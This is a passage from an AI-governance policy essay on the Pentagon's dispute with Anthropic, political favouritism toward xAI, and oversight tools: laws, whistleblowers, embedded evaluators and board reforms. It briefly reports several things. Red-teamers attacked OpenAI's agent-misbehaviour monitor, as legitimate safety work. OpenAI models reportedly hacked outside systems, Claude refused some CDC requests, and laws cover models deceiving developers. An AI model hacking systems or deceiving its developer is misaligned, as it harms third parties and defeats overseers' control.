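3. During an active operation, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about how the military was using Claude.
4. AI models are hard to inspect and easy to manipulate. Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, if it thought the military had crossed one of its lines.
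5. The company had become hostile in the press and used private negotiations for publicity, so the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

The government also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On November 20, Michael said that weapons developers are part of the Pentagon's supply chain and need tools they can use for weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

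The first reason is serious. A general planning an operation needs to know that a tool will work, and Hegseth answers to an elected president, whereas voters cannot remove Amodei. But that argument supports buying from another company, not making a housing agency stop using Claude to edit documents.

The court record weakens several of the other reasons. Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Anthropic also showed that it could not access or change a model once the military had installed it. The government stopped arguing otherwise but still argued that Anthropic could hide changes in a new model before delivery.

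Two courts reached different conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, given it no fair chance to respond first, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". She cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying "I think we are very close here" about a contract. She reasoned that a government that truly feared sabotage would probably not have kept negotiating with the company.

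The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its security concerns. The law in that case covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary, and the majority held that the Pentagon did not need to show bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the Pentagon did need to show bad intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

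The different laws explain much of the disagreement, but the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The Washington majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The timing fits, since Amodei had advocated regulation for years without punishment. Lin gave more weight to the fact that Anthropic's limits had also existed for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a high security clearance. She thought the difference was that the argument had become public.

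Lin's order still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

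The Pentagon's refusal to use Claude can be explained as a contract dispute. The government-wide ban and the attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all are much harder to explain that way. They went far beyond military systems, preceded the required findings, and came with attacks on the company's ideology. Together, these facts are the strongest evidence of retaliation in any of these cases.

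It is less clear how much Amodei's political standing mattered. In an internal memo that later leaked, he told staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban and said the contract reflected similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This might suggest that officials objected to Anthropic more than to its limits, but the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful" wording that Anthropic rejected. By April, White House officials were also discussing cooperation with Amodei on Anthropic's Mythos model, which suggests that the government's need for the technology limited its hostility.

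### What research on connected companies has found

Economists can compare hundreds of companies, which makes it easier to separate the effect of political ties from other explanations. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Raymond Fisman studied the share prices of 79 listed Indonesian companies during six episodes of rumours about President Suharto's health. Companies that a consulting firm had rated as more dependent on Suharto lost more each time. Fisman estimated that connections accounted for nearly a quarter of the value of the best-connected companies.

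Mara Faccio's *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) covered 20,202 listed companies in 47 countries and found 541 with a large shareholder or senior officer who was a politician or close to one. When a large shareholder or senior officer entered politics, the company's shares rose by a little over 2% on average. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) found that governments bailed out about 11% of connected companies between 1997 and 2002, compared with about 4% of similar companies without connections.

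In *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (2011), Yu and Yu found that US regulators were 38% less likely to detect fraud at companies that lobbied, and that those companies' frauds went undetected 117 days longer. Companies with something to hide may lobby more, so lobbying might not have caused all of the difference.

*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2023) addresses that problem by using close congressional elections, whose outcomes depend partly on luck. Companies whose candidates narrowly won later faced less enforcement and lower penalties, although they polluted no less. This study is the closest to the Memphis case.

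Political ties can also hurt a company. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues examined companies' requests for exemptions from Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. Only about 15% of requests succeeded. Larger donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by roughly four percentage points, and larger donations to Democrats lowered it by about three.

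In a 2012 study, Fisman and colleagues estimated the value of personal ties to Vice President Dick Cheney at zero. They concluded that American institutions limited the benefits of such ties, at least at that time.

These results make favouritism towards xAI and retaliation against Anthropic more plausible, but an average across hundreds of companies cannot show why an official made a particular decision. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Tesla's shares fell by about 14% on June 5, 2025, when Musk's quarrel with Trump became fully public. Investors evidently thought the friendship had some value to Tesla, but they may also have worried about losing customers or Musk being distracted. Few of the studied companies had a leader as prominent as Musk, and none of the studies tested whether connections led to less safe products.

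### Where a neutral explanation remains open

The evidence for retaliation against Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for favour towards xAI, but this may be partly because retaliation is easier to detect. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures online, and Anthropic could sue and obtain the government's memo. Officials did not have to announce any decision not to prosecute xAI over Grok's images, and US courts rarely review such decisions. A study of court cases alone would therefore find more retaliation than favour even if both were equally common.

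The turbine case became public only because the Clean Air Act lets private groups sue, which forced the Justice Department to state its reasons in writing. Private groups have no comparable right for most safety decisions about AI models. If a federal agency quietly dropped an inquiry into the release of a dangerous model, a hospital harmed by that model could not require the agency to explain why.

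The federal government's conduct towards xAI could therefore have a neutral explanation. The administration may have helped because it supports data centres and uses Grok, and it might have done the same for a developer with no political ties. Messages between SpaceX and the Justice Department before June 15 could show whether Musk's company asked for help and what officials said about him. The files on any inquiry into Grok's images could also show whether political ties mattered, especially if career staff had recommended a case and a political appointee had refused to bring it.

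## Outside checks: laws, auditors and embedded evaluators

To bind Elon Musk, a rule has to work even though he has the votes to replace most of SpaceX's board and his allies in Washington may choose not to enforce it. Many measures don't meet both conditions. Directors on a SpaceX safety committee would depend on his votes for their seats, and a federal fine would depend on officials whose party he has funded. State governments, foreign regulators, courts and the company's own employees depend less on his votes or his allies.

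### The White House accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

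The one-page document asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, both in training and after release, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

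The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor sets a common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. The text also mentions possible future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

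By signing, Musk committed xAI to more than he had promised before, but not to anything that could stop him. Neither of the two board committees that SpaceX planned at its listing had AI safety among its stated duties, so the company would need to create a new committee or expand an existing one's duties. In the hospital example, if the outside auditor confirmed the tester's finding on Tuesday and the committee asked for a delay on Wednesday, Musk could still remove the committee's members and release the model on Thursday. Breaking a public promise to the president might embarrass him, but nobody could take him to court for it.

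Anthropic has done the most in public since the accord. It gave a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, access close to that of its own staff. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors agents for misbehaviour and found several new weaknesses. They published the results on October 22, though they may have planned the work before the accord.

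METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows no review of Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI between the accord and early November. Those companies may have chosen other evaluators. xAI has previously given METR access to its models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

### What the law already requires

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have gone further than the accord, because developers who ignore their laws can be fined.

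| Law | What large developers must report | Outside audit | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; a summary of risk tests at each major release; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
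| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to the European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

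The tester's finding would probably not count as an incident in California, because SB 53 mainly covers events that have already hurt someone and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test. xAI would have to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it released the model, so the state might learn of the danger on Thursday, at the same time as the public. No Californian official could order a delay under the act.

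The fines are also small for a company of this size. SpaceX's AI division took in $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every 50 minutes. SB 53 is more useful for the disclosures it requires. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general, whom Musk can't dismiss or outvote, enforces it.

Among outside checks, the EU's rules come closest to binding Musk. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1 billion if the Commission counted all of SpaceX's revenue, annualized from the second quarter. But xAI could still release the model in the United States, and the Commission has been slow to decide its other cases against Musk's companies. The US government can also retaliate against European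 officials, as it did after the Commission fined X.

Nobody has settled who is fit to audit AI developers, either. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. This is a modest step, but it would help when a developer picks and pays its own auditor, because the risk of removal from a public register would give the auditor a reason to be honest that the developer does not control.

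### Federal attempts to override the states

State laws are hard for a president's allies to block, so a federal law overriding them would help a politically connected leader more than the dropping of any single inquiry. Senator Ted Cruz has repeatedly pushed for such a law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a judge might strike one down in response to a lawsuit. The same month, xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to summarise their training data.

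People can favor one national rule without wanting to help anyone in particular, because developers sell the same model in every state and fifty sets of reporting rules would cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. In 2025 two policy writers, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, urged safety advocates to accept a broad ban on state laws in exchange for federal regulation of the most capable models. They expected the advocates' bargaining position to weaken as the industry spent more on elections. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* replied that the public wanted regulation, so advocates should offer much less. Its writer, Shakeel Hashim, would let a new federal law override state laws only on the narrow subject it covered.

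Both sides of that argument focused mostly on what the federal rules would require. When a developer's leader has friends in Washington, who can enforce the rules matters at least as much. If only a federal agency could bring a case, one appointee could decide not to. Congress could avoid this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as it did with children's online privacy, or by letting private groups sue, as the NAACP has done over xAI's turbines.

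Any bill that the present Congress leaves unfinished lapses in January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is among the strictest. It would make developers put their most advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. Musk's shareholder votes would not protect his company from these requirements. However, the president can dismiss the energy secretary, whose department would run the programme, and Trump could veto the bill, which would then need two thirds of both houses to pass. Congress can hold hearings without the president's approval, so the new Congress will find it easier to get information about AI developers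 than to regulate them.

### Employees who report dangers

None of these authorities can act on a warning that stays inside the company. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff do sometimes speak openly and stay at their company. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent systems under control. But Hubinger is senior and well known, and a junior tester would risk more by speaking out.

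SB 53 would protect the tester in the hospital example, at least if she works in California, because her job is to assess such risks. She could report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. If xAI then dismissed her, she could sue. If she showed that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

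Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. The company need not share a report with a director or officer accused in it, an exception that suits a company with a dominant leader well. But a quarterly briefing comes far too late for a release that is days away, so employees' ability to report to the attorney general matters more.

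The act has two large gaps. It protects people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, but not an engineer who finds the same evidence by chance. It also concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. A model that helped to shut down one small hospital might not meet that threshold, and the sexual images that Grok produced certainly would not. California's general employment law protects people who report lawbreaking, but releasing a dangerous model is often legal.

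Since listing its shares, SpaceX has been subject to a federal law that protects employees who report that investors were misled. An employee who knew that SpaceX had hidden a serious test result from shareholders could report it under this law, and the company could not force her to arbitrate a retaliation claim. The SEC can also pay informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend similar protection to AI workers across the United States, including those who report dangers that don't involve a breach of the law.

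These protections pass the test better than most, because a controlling shareholder cannot vote them away and a fired employee can go to court herself. However, they produce information that somebody else still has to act on.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 12 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access at the same level as its own employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", so The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists xAI among the companies that supported Amodei's call. Musk's statement included no evaluator, date or level of access, so it did not commit xAI to anything that anyone could check. The accord he signed two weeks later promises an outside evaluator but does not specify what that person may see.

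Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have desks at the company, use its hardware, and can see roughly what its own risk assessors see. They may not see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic fears that the design could leak because METR also works with other developers, but it says it will usually share design details after an internal review if they are important (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

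Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence rules out owning Anthropic shares. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. Other evaluators have terms that protect their independence less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

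METR's own terms at Anthropic have varied a great deal within a few months:

| Work | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, published September 22 | The model, for ten business days | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text |
| Study of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published November 5 | Internal data and interviews with staff, over about 11 weeks | Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could say that it had |
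| Embedded team, announced October 15 | Most internal systems, continuously | Anthropic has no veto and can remove only narrow categories of information, and METR can object in public |

The first row comes from METR (2026) and the last from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

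The November study is separate from the embedded team, but it gives the best idea so far of what close access can achieve. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but contradicted it by finding it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked already crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). All this appeared in the same month as Anthropic's stock market listing, when the company had good reason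 to want a less alarming assessment.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worried METR. That is a fair argument, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would make it too. ETV Bharat identifies McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he also helps to decide whether the models are safe.

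Cotra (2026) has a more basic doubt about embedded evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A financial auditor compares a company's books with well-known accounting rules, whereas METR has to use its judgment, and readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust that judgment. She wrote this before the November study, which supported her argument.

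Outside checks can also be too slow. Judging by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training at least one more model during the 11 weeks METR spent on its study. Checking a system arguably took longer than building one at Anthropic this autumn. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish both how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it, so that readers can compare the two.

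Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change course, whereas METR can only publish. If xAI adopted the same scheme, Musk would choose the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement when the contract allowed. A damning report would then have an effect only if customers, staff or regulators acted on it. The Pentagon or another large customer could strengthen the scheme by making evaluators' access a condition of its contracts, since SpaceX would lose money if it shut them out.

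### Proposals to limit a leader's power

**Expiry dates for extra votes.** A sunset clause would end Musk's extra votes after a set period, which the investors' association CII thinks should be seven years at most. At Meta, such a clause would cut Zuckerberg's share of the votes from about 61% to 13.5%. It would change less at SpaceX, where Musk would still have 46% of the votes, based on the figures at the listing. Holders of more than 85% of all the other shares would have to vote against him to defeat him on an ordinary resolution. Ending the separate Class B vote on directors and on his own removal would be the more important change.

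Some founders would respond by keeping their companies private, and the public would learn less about them. Seven years is also a long time in AI development. Since Class B holders must approve any change to their own rights, Musk would have to agree to the clause unless a law or the stock exchange imposed it. Exchanges compete for large listings, so neither of the big American ones has much reason to be the first to require it.

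An AI developer's board could include one or two safety directors whom the controlling shareholder can neither choose nor remove. They would serve fixed terms that only serious misconduct could end early. There are precedents in Italy, which reserves board seats at listed companies for minority shareholders' candidates, and in the United States, where the Pentagon approves outside directors at foreign-owned companies that do classified work. Two directors on a board of nine could be outvoted, so they would need a power of their own, such as the power to delay a release by 30 days.

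Of these reforms, only this one would involve someone with real power before Thursday. It would slow a developer down somewhat, and a month's delay could let a rival take a market. The hard part is deciding who appoints the directors. Minority shareholders may want faster releases than Musk does. If the government appointed them, Musk's allies would choose the safety directors at SpaceX, and officials who tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor would choose Anthropic's. An independent trust avoids both problems, as long as the leader cannot amend its terms.

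The White House let Musk judge his own conflicts of interest in 2025. A stricter law could require executives who take government posts to recuse themselves from certain decisions in both jobs. A colleague in government would decide anything that affected the executive's company, and a named deputy at the company would take over its safety decisions and its sales to the government. An ethics office outside the White House would publish the list of subjects the executive had to avoid. Some experts would refuse to serve on those terms, and the government would lose their advice.

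Even when an official publishes a recusal, the decision passes to people who know what the official wants and may owe him their jobs. A recusal rule would also not limit Musk's influence now that he is out of government, because that influence comes from his money and contracts.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers keep a register of decisions. Before an important step, the developer would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. It would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary that named the decision-maker but not the objectors. The register would cover releases and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A later review would judge whether the decision-maker had answered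 the warnings in writing, and would not condemn a reasonable decision merely because it turned out badly.

A developer could start keeping the register next week without anyone's permission, though it would add some paperwork and increase the company's risk in court. Lawyers for a harmed hospital would ask for the register first, so the company's own lawyers would advise everyone to write as little as possible in it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that staff might log an objection only after the decision, too late to change anything. At xAI, the name in the register would often be Musk's, and nobody inside the company could act on it. The register would still be worth having because it could show who set the rules for a product such as Grok's image generator.

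In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central regulator could keep up with developers who adjust their models almost weekly. He proposes that the government license several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would cover the whole company, including its internal practices and the models that only its staff use. In return, a certified developer would be protected from injury lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed much the same plan.

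Victims would bear much of the loss. If criminals used a certified developer's model to attack the hospital, its patients might have no claim against the developer, however careless the release had been. Certifiers who compete for developers' business also have a reason to be lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and he argues that competition would show which methods of oversight work.

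Musk could decline to have xAI certified. xAI would then face lawsuits that its certified rivals avoided, and Musk, who owns nearly half of SpaceX, would bear much of the loss himself. That would put more pressure on him than his own directors can. Several competing certifiers would also make it harder for a hostile official to punish one developer, as the Pentagon tried with Anthropic. But the government would license the certifiers, so an administration friendly to Musk could license one that required little of xAI. The scheme would constrain him only if a certifier could withdraw xAI's certificate without losing its own licence.
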